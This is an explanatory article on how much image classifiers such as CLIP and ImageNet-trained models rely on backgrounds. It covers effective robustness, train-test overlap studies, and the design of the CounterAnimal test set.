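# Background reliance in CLIP and ImageNet-trained vision models, and how test design shapes the comparison

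## What does it mean for an image model to rely on the background?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a list of categories, such as "polar bear" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts the network until its answers fit a very large number of photographs with labels or captions, but doesn't indicate which pixels belong to the object. If most of the polar bears in these photographs stand on snow, the white ground helps the network get "polar bear" right, and it may learn to use the ground as well as the bear. This doesn't reduce its accuracy as long as the bears it is shown are on snow.

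In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested one classifier on polar bear photos from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. Choosing among 1,000 possible names, the classifier correctly identified 97.62% of the bears on snow and 70.91% of the bears on grass. The photos belong to CounterAnimal, a test set that shows each of 45 kinds of animal against both usual and unusual backgrounds.

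A spurious feature is a property of the image, such as its background, that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the object. Snow is a spurious feature for polar bears, since a polar bear on grass is still a polar bear. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data, such as training on photos of polar bears mostly in snow and testing on photos of them on grass. Background reliance is the degree to which a model's prediction changes when only the background changes.

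By that last definition, the 27-point gap only suggests that the model relies on the background, because the two groups of photos differ in other ways too. The photos on grass show other bears, perhaps farther away or in flatter light. A strict measurement would keep the same bear and replace the snow. Accuracy on familiar photos is also weak evidence about reliance, because a model that relies heavily on the background can score very well on test photos from the same places as its training photos.

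### Labels and captions

ImageNet-1K, the standard training set for classifiers, contains about 1.28 million photos, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. A model trained on it has two parts. The backbone, a network architecture such as ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16, turns a photo into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The final layer holds another list of numbers for each class and compares the embedding with each list to produce 1,000 scores. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Supervised training raises the probability of the correct class, batch after batch. The resulting "ImageNet model" can only classify a photo as one of these 1,000 classes.

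OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learns from captions instead. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but found this slow. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption. One encoder turns images into embeddings and another does so for captions, in a shared space where the two can be compared. Training increases the similarity of the true pairs and reduces that of all the others. A batch of 32,768 pairs has over a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are correct. Other groups have since used the same method on other data, and the resulting models are also called "CLIP models".

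CLIP models measure the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This also lets the models classify photos without any training on the task, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, usually from a template such as "A photo of a [label].", and the model embeds the texts and picks the one closest to the image. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy by using this template instead of bare class names, partly because web captions are seldom single words.

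The example below uses three labels and invented similarities to show how the probabilities are calculated and how a background can affect them. Multiplying each similarity by a scaling factor and then applying softmax gives the probabilities. Training sets the scaling factor, up to a maximum of 100, which is the value used here. The bear is pixel for pixel the same in both photos.

| Text | Similarity, bear on snow | Probability | Similarity, same bear on grass | Probability |
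|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a polar bear. | 0.30 | 95.0% | 0.27 | 24.5% |
| A photo of a brown bear. | 0.27 | 4.7% | 0.28 | 66.5% |
| A photo of a sheep. | 0.24 | 0.2% | 0.26 | 9.0% |

Grass has moved the image embedding slightly away from "polar bear" and towards animals that people photograph in fields. No similarity changes by more than 0.03, but the answer changes because the scaling factor magnifies small differences. The answer also depends on the list of labels. Without "brown bear" on the list, the model would label the photo on grass a polar bear with 73% probability, and a test that counts only right and wrong answers would show no harm from the grass.

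Both kinds of model end with much the same computation, which compares the image with lists of numbers. An ImageNet model uses 1,000 lists that it learned from labelled photos, whereas a CLIP model uses lists that its text encoder generates on request. The larger difference is in the training data. Anything an ImageNet model has learned about snow and bears came from ImageNet, while a CLIP model learned it from the web.

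### Which web?

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on 400 million image–text pairs. Radford and colleagues collected pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI published the models but not the data, so nobody outside the company can count, for example, how many of the polar bears in the training images stand on snow. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still lists the data as unreleased.

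Public substitutes exist, including the dataset that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B*. They took images and the accompanying descriptive text from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and kept an English pair only if the similarity between image and text was at least 0.28 according to one of OpenAI's CLIP models. Filtering removed about nine-tenths of the candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. LAION-2B is the English part of this dataset. LAION-400M, the training set of the model in the polar bear example, is a smaller dataset from the same group.

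Two later datasets were filtered more strictly. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reduced a pool of 12.8 billion pairs to the 1.4 billion of DataComp-1B, again with a CLIP filter, and added a selection step based on ImageNet. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to filter pairs and kept the top 15% of the same pool as DFN-2B. DFN-5B comes from a larger pool of 42 billion. The filtering network started from OpenAI's CLIP weights, and its training included ImageNet-1K.

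Filtering complicates the contrast between "web data" and "ImageNet data". OpenAI's model influenced which examples went into all these public sets, and ImageNet also influenced the selection for DataComp-1B and the DFN sets. A difference between two CLIP models may therefore come from how their data was filtered as much as from its origin on the web.

### Early demonstrations

Researchers were concerned about background reliance before CLIP existed. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with a commercial tagging service that labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photos of cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

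For a proper experiment, they used camera traps, which are fixed cameras in the wild triggered by heat or movement. The background at each camera barely changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. They assembled 57,868 images covering 15 animal classes from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, on photos from ten of the places, then tested it on photos from the same places on other days and from nine places not used in training. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones.

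A second test in the same paper suggests that scenery does not explain the whole difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped every photo to a box around the animal, error rates fell to 8.14% in the old places and 19.56% in the new ones, which halved the gap from 22 points to 11. The remaining gap could come from background left inside the boxes and from differences between cameras in lighting, angle and type. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses these photos to test wildlife recognition across regions, lists poor light, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and extreme close-ups among their difficulties. The 2018 experiment is good evidence that classifiers fail in unfamiliar places, but weaker evidence that the background causes those failures.

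Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, came closer to changing the background alone. They created ImageNet-9 by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), then made edited versions of it. In some versions they removed the object and filled the hole. In others they pasted the object onto the background of a different photo, either from the same class or from a random class.

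The key comparison is between those two pasted versions, because both have the rough edges left by cutting and pasting, which can lower accuracy by themselves. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photos, 82.3% with a background from the same class and 76.3% with a random one. Of the 20 points lost between the original photos and the random backgrounds, 14 were lost even when the new background fit the object's class. Xiao and colleagues therefore count only the remaining 6 points, which they call the background gap. The gap was 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet-trained models they tested and 13 to 22 for models trained only on the nine classes. They suspected that finer class distinctions or more training data explained the smaller gap with full ImageNet training, but neither accounted for much of the difference, and they left the question open.

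Other results from ImageNet-9 are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Models trained on backgrounds alone classified 40–50% of the test photos correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds do contain information about the object's class. For 87.5% of objects, the researchers could find at least one background that made the model name the background's class instead, but they were searching for the worst case, and ordinary backgrounds are less misleading. They also estimate that a model trained on the nine classes needs the background for about 35% of the test photos, because it classified the original photos correctly but failed when the object was put on a random background. Some of those failures could come from a misleading new background or from the editing, rather than from losing the original background, so 35% is probably too high.

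Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at guessing the class from the background alone, yet random backgrounds misled them less. Being able to classify an image from its background is evidently different from being misled by the background, and background reliance, as defined above, refers to the latter.

Newer models still rely on the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, on ImageNet objects pasted into scenes from photos of other classes, ranging from closely related to very remote. Accuracy fell steadily as the scene's class became less related to the object's, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the best matches to the worst. The steady decline depends on how relatedness is measured. The paper based its measure on which classes ImageNet classifiers represent as similar, and distances based on CLIP's text embeddings or on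 a dictionary of word meanings gave curves of a different shape. A minority of scenes, more often ones with signs of people than wild ones, showed the opposite trend.

### When the background is good evidence

Using context is not in itself a mistake. People use it too, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and it may be indispensable when the object is blurred or distorted. The same may be true when the object is only a few pixels across.

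Suppose a pale smudge in the distance could equally well be a polar bear or a sheep, and snow is twenty times as common behind polar bears as behind sheep. If there is snow behind it, the odds are twenty to one for a polar bear, and a classifier that ignored the snow would ignore the best evidence in the photo. Now suppose the animal is in plain view on grass, its shape favours "polar bear" by a thousand to one, and the grass favours "sheep" by twenty to one. If the two clues are independent, multiplying them still gives odds of fifty to one for a polar bear.

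A classifier trained on photos with hardly any polar bears on grass might give the grass far too much weight, say five thousand to one against "polar bear", and misclassify a bear that is clearly visible. Even a sensible weight can become inaccurate, because it reflects how often bears and grass appeared together in the training photos, and those frequencies don't hold in a zoo or on the summer tundra.

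Removing the background can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the photos. Bersch and colleagues placed objects from ordinary ImageNet photos on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, and accuracy dropped by about 12 to 16 points. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, classified objects with the background masked out on several tests built around misleading backgrounds, including CounterAnimal and the random-background version of ImageNet-9, and accuracy rose on all of them. Their method must first pick the right object mask, and one of the two ways they tried uses the true label, which a classifier in use would not have. The findings don't contradict each other, because ImageNet photos mostly show objects in expected settings, where the background usually helps.

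## Why were CLIP models thought to be more robust than ImageNet models?

When CLIP appeared in 2021, researchers already knew that image classifiers often did well on the test photos that came with their training set and much worse on others. In the blog post introducing CLIP, OpenAI compared this to a student passing an exam by studying only past papers. OpenAI argued that a zero-shot model couldn't "cheat" in this way because it never trains on the benchmark, so its score would be a better guide to its performance elsewhere.

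Radford and colleagues described the same idea in terms of spurious features. A model that never trained on ImageNet should be unable to exploit a pattern that holds only in ImageNet. They added in a footnote that the model could still exploit spurious patterns that its training data share with the test data. This caveat matters for backgrounds because most polar bears may appear on snow in both web photos and ImageNet photos.

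### The ImageNet variants

The main evidence that CLIP models were more robust came from test sets that use ImageNet's classes but different images. ImageNetV2, the closest to the original, repeats the collection of ImageNet's test photos, and its photos differ from the originals because of changes in the crowdsourcing process. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, while ImageNet-R contains art, patterns and other renditions of 200 of them. For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed real objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. Of its classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's. ImageNet-A contains unedited photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

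Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of ImageNet's own test photos correctly, but the ResNet did far worse than CLIP on the variants.

| Test set | What changes from ImageNet | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | A repeat of the collection | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
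| ImageNet-R | Renditions instead of photos | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches instead of photos | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Only photos that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because several of the variants cover fewer classes than ImageNet. Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, which probably helps explain why CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. CLIP's 74-point lead on ImageNet-A is also partly due to how the photos were selected. They are photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 with the same training is likely to misclassify them too.

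CLIP's lead is smallest on ImageNetV2, the variant most like ImageNet, and two of its larger leads are on drawings and other renditions. Only ObjectNet deliberately varies the background, but it also varies rotation and viewpoint. A model could do well on it by recognising a chair on its side, regardless of how much the model relies on the background. So none of the five test sets isolates background reliance, though people often cited them together as evidence that CLIP had learned to use the right features.

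Radford and colleagues also used two sets of video frames. Across all seven tests, zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Some of the improvement on the video tests came from the labels. ImageNet has no "person" class, so an ImageNet model's predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" are counted as "person", whereas a CLIP model can use that label directly. Using each test's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on one of the video sets and 8.3 on the other, but by only 2.3 on ObjectNet.

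### Effective robustness

It is hard to compare the robustness of models with different ImageNet accuracies, because the more accurate model usually does better on shifted images as well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two imaginary models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, so it would be odd to call it more robust.

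Their solution was to measure what ordinary models do and to look for departures from it. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers, 78 of which had standard ImageNet training and no special technique to make them robust. Plotting each standard model's shifted accuracy against its standard accuracy gave points close to a line. The line supplies a baseline β, the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance above or below it:

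ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁ is its standard accuracy and acc₂ is its shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues used the log odds of a correct answer instead of raw percentages so that they could fit a straight line.

Suppose that, on the fitted line, the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. An ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1 under the shift, or 66.7% accuracy. The imaginary model that scored 75% is therefore 8.3 points above the line. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%, so the model that scored 76% is 5.8 points below the line. Lines fitted to real results fit well on ImageNetV2, where standard accuracy explained practically all the variation in shifted accuracy among the standard models (r² = 1.00), and on ObjectNet, where it explained 95%. A single straight line doesn't fit ImageNet-A,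 because of how its photos were selected.

Two models that tie on ImageNet have the same β, so CLIP's 5.8-point lead over the ResNet-101 on ImageNetV2 is also a difference in effective robustness. For the variants with fewer classes, Taori and colleagues calculate standard accuracy on the matching classes only, where two models that tie on all 1,000 classes may not tie. This could change the leads in the table somewhat, but it is very unlikely to change them by 35 points or more.

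CLIP's leads were remarkable in 2021. Taori and colleagues had found that most robustness techniques, such as special data augmentation, did not help on natural distribution shifts after adjusting for standard accuracy. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even the best of those models gained only about 1 to 2 points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images did slightly worse under these shifts than its standard accuracy predicted.

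A high ρ doesn't make a model useful, because some training methods raised it while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy. On one test of neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to pixels were on average 6.7 points above the line. But a ResNet-50 trained this way was 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same model without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness. Zero-shot CLIP scored higher than the ResNet-101 on both measures.

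CLIP lost most of its effective robustness when Radford and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet. They kept its image embeddings and trained a new final layer for them on ImageNet's labelled photos. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but fell on the other four variants, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). Much of the loss in effective robustness follows from how it is calculated. The baseline rises with ImageNet accuracy, so a model that improves only on ImageNet moves closer to the baseline. But accuracy itself fell on four variants, which is consistent with the new layer having learned patterns specific to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues raised that possibility and wrote that they had no confident answer.

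### Images or captions?

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in many ways, so comparing them couldn't show which differences affected robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images to captions.

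Earlier work had already made the number of training images an unlikely cause of CLIP's apparent robustness. When researchers trained models on random subsets of the same data, accuracy on the standard and shifted test sets fell along the same trend line, so effective robustness didn't change.

To test whether captions made CLIP more robust, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, the text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and text, and standard classifiers with the same encoder on the images and labels. The CLIP models followed roughly the same line as other ImageNet models, so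 captions alone had not made them more robust.

These CLIP models were weak, with the best reaching 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a benefit of captions might appear only in better models. Fang and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison in the other direction, on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned images. They trained a network on the images alone, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, used any matches as labels and discarded the text. Without a language model, this procedure produced a classifier about as accurate as one from CLIP training on the same data.

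They concluded that the more diverse training images were the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. Captions help indirectly by sparing researchers from labelling hundreds of millions of varied images by hand. Consistent with this, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that zero-shot CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data, YFCC-15M, LAION or DataComp were the most robust to shifts from ImageNet, whereas those trained on ImageNet-Captions were no more robust than supervised ImageNet models.

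This explanation leaves open why the web images help. Their variety might teach a network what bananas look like in general, so that it can recognise one in a style absent from its training data. Or the web images might already include many drawings of bananas. OpenAI's post gives an early hint of how much this coverage matters. Zero-shot CLIP could read many kinds of text in images but classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI attributed this to poor generalisation to images outside the training data.

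### Whose standard test?

Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy to measure a model's performance before any distribution shift. This is reasonable for ImageNet models, whose training and test photos come from the same source, but CLIP models are trained on other data, so ImageNet is already a shift for them. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi and colleagues used YFCC-15M as a second baseline alongside ImageNet and showed that the measured robustness of CLIP models depends on which standard test set is used as the baseline.

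The choice of standard test can change whether a CLIP model looks unusually robust, even when the models' predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a CLIP model and an ImageNet model both score 70% on ImageNet, but they score 60% and 45% on a set of unusual photos. Because their ImageNet accuracy is equal, the CLIP model's 15-point lead on the unusual photos looks like extra robustness. Now suppose that the CLIP model scores 80% on ordinary web photos and the ImageNet model scores 50%. If web photos are the standard test, the CLIP model starts 30 points ahead, so a 15-point lead on the unusual photos is no surprise.

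*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) compares a CLIP model trained on about 200 million LAION images with one trained on the same images plus ImageNet's training photos. The extra photos, less than 1% of the data, raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7%. Accuracy barely changed on ImageNet-R (72.6% to 72.9%) and fell slightly on ObjectNet (44.8% to 44.0%). The accuracy expected on these variants rises with ImageNet accuracy, so the second model has less effective robustness on both, although it is about as accurate on them as the first.

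How much the choice of reference test matters depends on the claim. It is irrelevant to someone who only needs to know which model classifies more sketches correctly. It matters for the broader belief that web training makes a model less fragile in general, because with ImageNet as the baseline, only the ImageNet-trained model starts from a test that matches its training data. *Interpreting CLIP* keeps ImageNet as the reference because most zero-shot CLIP models are "without doubt" more robust to shifts from ImageNet. That may well be right, but it is a narrower claim than the one people often took from the original results.

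### Does the web already contain the test?

CLIP's 400 million training images from the web might have included some of the test images, so Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on 35 datasets. They found a median overlap of 2.2%. Accuracy on a full dataset rarely differed by more than 0.1 points from accuracy on only the images with no detected duplicate, and never by more than 0.6. ObjectNet couldn't overlap, because its photos appeared after OpenAI had collected its data. The researchers warned that they couldn't check how many duplicates the detector had missed among 400 million images. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that nobody outside OpenAI could check the unreleased data either.

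The public LAION data allowed Mayilvahanan and colleagues to run a stricter test, in which they measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. By this measure, 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A LAION-trained model was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data. It classified about 35% of sketches correctly when their nearest neighbours in the training data were only remotely similar, and up to 69% when the training data contained a near-copy.

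To remove this advantage, the researchers found the ImageNet training photo most similar to each test image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photo was. If the closest ImageNet photo to a sketch had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted any LAION image above 0.6. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's are. The researchers then added ImageNet's training photos, trained new CLIP models from scratch, and compared them with a model trained on the same mixture without the deletions.

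| Test set used for pruning | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| Six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

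Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. Based on the trend for ImageNet models, a model with this one's ImageNet accuracy of 68.3% would be expected to score roughly 14%. The gap of about 31 points is its effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took this as evidence that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance and that the scale and diversity of its training data help it learn features that generalise.

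They also pointed out a weakness in the experiment. Pruning removed dog sketches that resembled those in the test, but left plenty of sketches of other things, from which a model could still learn what sketches are like in general.

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove all renditions from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether an image kept fine-grained texture, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the data that the 2023 study had pruned against all six test sets.

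The new training set, LAION-Natural, has about 57 million images that the classifier marked as natural with 98% precision. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one CLIP model on it and another on a random LAION sample of the same size, then tested both on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style. Accuracy on renditions was 39.6% with the random sample and 17.8% with LAION-Natural. When they replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%. The LAION-Natural model was slightly more accurate than the random-sample model on natural images (39.7% against 37.0%), so its lower accuracy on renditions doesn't reflect a generally worse model.

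The follow-up overturns the earlier conclusion for drawings. CLIP does well on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch largely because its training data include many renditions. The paper also makes the broader claim that the generalisation of web-trained models is an illusion, but its own results on photographs don't support this. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A combined, models trained on LAION-Natural, which leaves out renditions, had about the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data.

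The photographic variants are the relevant ones for backgrounds, but there is less evidence about them. The 2023 study found few LAION images closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet's own photos are, and deleting them made almost no difference. But none of these studies deleted every photo of an object in an odd place or at an odd angle, which would be a photographic equivalent of deleting all sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other kinds of shift, but concede that many are hard to define precisely. If web data contain enough photos of chairs lying on beds, CLIP's score on ObjectNet could come from familiarity with such scenes, and would then not show how well CLIP handles scenes that are also rare on the web.

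### Averages and the line

Researchers also often inferred from the straight lines in these plots that harmful spurious features were uncommon in practice. If models gained standard accuracy by relying on spurious features, the most accurate models should do worst when those features change, and the line should slope downwards, but it nearly always slopes upwards.

That inference can fail when the test set mixes different kinds of photos. For example, a shifted test might contain 80% easy photos and 20% photos with misleading backgrounds. If an older model classifies 70% of the easy photos and 50% of the misleading ones correctly, its overall accuracy is 66%. If a newer model scores 90% and 30%, its overall accuracy is 78%. The newer model is 12 points more accurate overall, even though it is 20 points less accurate on the misleading photos.

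In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden groups in existing benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained several hundred to 4,200 models and recorded which of them classified each shifted example correctly. They then used an optimisation method, OODSelect, to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse.

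One benchmark was a set of camera-trap photos from Beery and colleagues. Standard and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 over all the photos from a new location, but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 of them (about 16%). The photos in this subset tended to show animals partly hidden or in infrared, while the rest looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset with about three-quarters of the images. In PACS, which tests recognition across artistic styles, only about 6% of the images formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

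A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset with one group of models and tested it on others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, which suggests that the method found more than difficult or mislabelled examples. It's less certain that spurious features explain every subset, because the method selects images by the pattern of errors and doesn't identify a cause. For example, an animal half hidden behind a bush is harder to recognise, whatever the model has learned about backgrounds.

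The study shows that a high average, or a neat upward line, can't rule out a problem with backgrounds. It isn't evidence that CLIP's high averages hide such a problem, because it didn't use the ImageNet variants and it compared models trained on the same data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues more broadly that many popular benchmarks leave out the shifts in spurious correlations that would do harm.

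A related difficulty is that the ImageNet variants all take ImageNet as their starting point. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R use styles that ImageNet mostly lacks, ObjectNet varies the settings and angles in which objects appear, and ImageNet-A consists of photos that an ImageNet model misclassified. CLIP was trained on different images, whose regularities may also be different, and none of the five variants was designed to find photos that break those regularities. CLIP's high scores could mean that it relies little on spurious features, or that it relies on some that these images seldom disturb. It remained an open question whether tests aimed at ImageNet's weaknesses could reveal CLIP's.

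## How does CounterAnimal measure reliance on the background?

ImageNet-A exposes the weaknesses of ImageNet models because its photos were chosen using an ImageNet model. Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to CLIP when they built CounterAnimal, using a CLIP model to decide which animals and backgrounds to keep. A model used in this way is called the selector model.

The photos are unedited. This avoids the rough edges of ImageNet-9's pasted images, but each background comes with different animals.

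### Collecting and labelling the photos

Wang and colleagues searched iNaturalist for animals in ImageNet's 1,000 classes and took the latest 300 to 800 photos of each. Because the animals all belong to ImageNet classes, ImageNet models can be tested on the photos. Recent photos are less likely to be in training sets collected years earlier.

The researchers then went through the photos by hand and removed those that showed the wrong animal or more than one kind of object, and those with damaged or missing pixels. They also removed photos in which the animal was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the frame. This last step excluded many photos in which the background would be the best evidence of what the animal was, such as those of a distant, blurry animal. The remaining animals still aren't equally easy to recognise on every background. For example, a vulture usually spreads its wings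 in the sky but folds them in a tree, where it may also be behind a branch.

Next, Wang and colleagues gave each photo one of 14 background labels: ground, water, earth, sand, snow, grass, human, sky, road, rock, shrub, indoor, tree or outdoor. "Human" includes animals held in someone's hand, as many of the dung beetles are. They acknowledge that the labels overlap, and they left out photos that were hard to label. Some of the overlap remains in the paper's tables. The black swan's second background is "ground" in one table and "earth" in another, which hardly matters. The difference matters more for the bulbul, whose second background is grass in one table and trees in another.

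### Choosing the two groups

Wang and colleagues selected the animals and backgrounds using CLIP-LAION400M-ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 backbone, trained on LAION-400M. The model classified every photo by choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names, using the template "A photo of [label].". They calculated its accuracy for each animal on each background, and kept an animal only if the accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photos with the highest-accuracy background formed the common group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the counter group. Finally, they checked the photos and removed any that the labellers had got wrong.

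This left 45 classes, with 7,174 photos in the common group and 5,926 in the counter group, or about 159 and 132 per class. The selector's drop in the finished dataset ranges from 10 points for the king snake to 68 points for the water snake, so every class is well above the 5-point threshold.

The groups are defined by the selector's accuracy, not by how often an animal appears on a background. In the first version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), Wang and colleagues introduced the common group as animals on frequent backgrounds and the counter group as animals on less common but plausible ones, but they assigned photos to the groups by highest and lowest CLIP accuracy. The later version uses the more accurate names "easy" and "hard", and its abstract describes looking for pairs of groups between which a CLIP model shows a large drop. It still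 describes the backgrounds as more and less common, and other researchers have kept this reading. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, describes the two halves as common and uncommon backgrounds.

Defining the "common" background by the selector's accuracy can give the opposite result from defining it by frequency. Suppose 60% of web photos of an animal show it on rock, 30% on grass and 10% in water, and the selector's accuracy is 55% on rock, 70% on grass and 85% in water. CounterAnimal would label water "common" and rock "counter", although rock is six times as frequent, and would exclude the photos on grass.

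Wang and colleagues chose the groups so that the selector would score higher on the common group, so its own drop is guaranteed. With about a hundred photos per group, some of that drop will be due to chance. The 45 classes also aren't a random sample of animals, so the average drop doesn't estimate how much an unusual background typically lowers accuracy. Other models' results on the same photos are more informative.

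### Scoring a model

The basic measure is class-wise accuracy, which Wang and colleagues calculate separately for the common and counter groups:

ACC(c) = correctly classified photos of class c ÷ all photos of class c

A model's accuracy on a group is the plain average of these 45 numbers, so a class with 50 photos counts as much as one with 300. The drop is accuracy on the common group minus accuracy on the counter group. For the selector, the averages are 67.13% and 36.95%, a drop of 30.18 points. Counting every photo equally would raise the drop to 35.08 points, because the largest classes would have more influence.

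The table gives the selector's results for six of the classes.

| Animal | Common background | Accuracy | Counter background | Accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% | 26.71 |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Ground | 68.87% | 24.76 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% | 45.92 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Human | 17.02% | 39.90 |
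| Water snake | Water | 68.87% | Ground | 1.23% | 67.65 |
| Mink | Grass | 18.18% | Water | 0.00% | 18.18 |

By this measure, the change of background hurts recognition of the vulture much more than the polar bear, but measured in odds, it hurts recognition of the polar bear more. The odds of a correct answer for the polar bear fall from about 41 to 1 on snow to 2.4 to 1 on grass, a factor of 17. For the vulture, they fall from about 7 to 1 in the sky to 0.7 to 1 in trees, a factor of 10.

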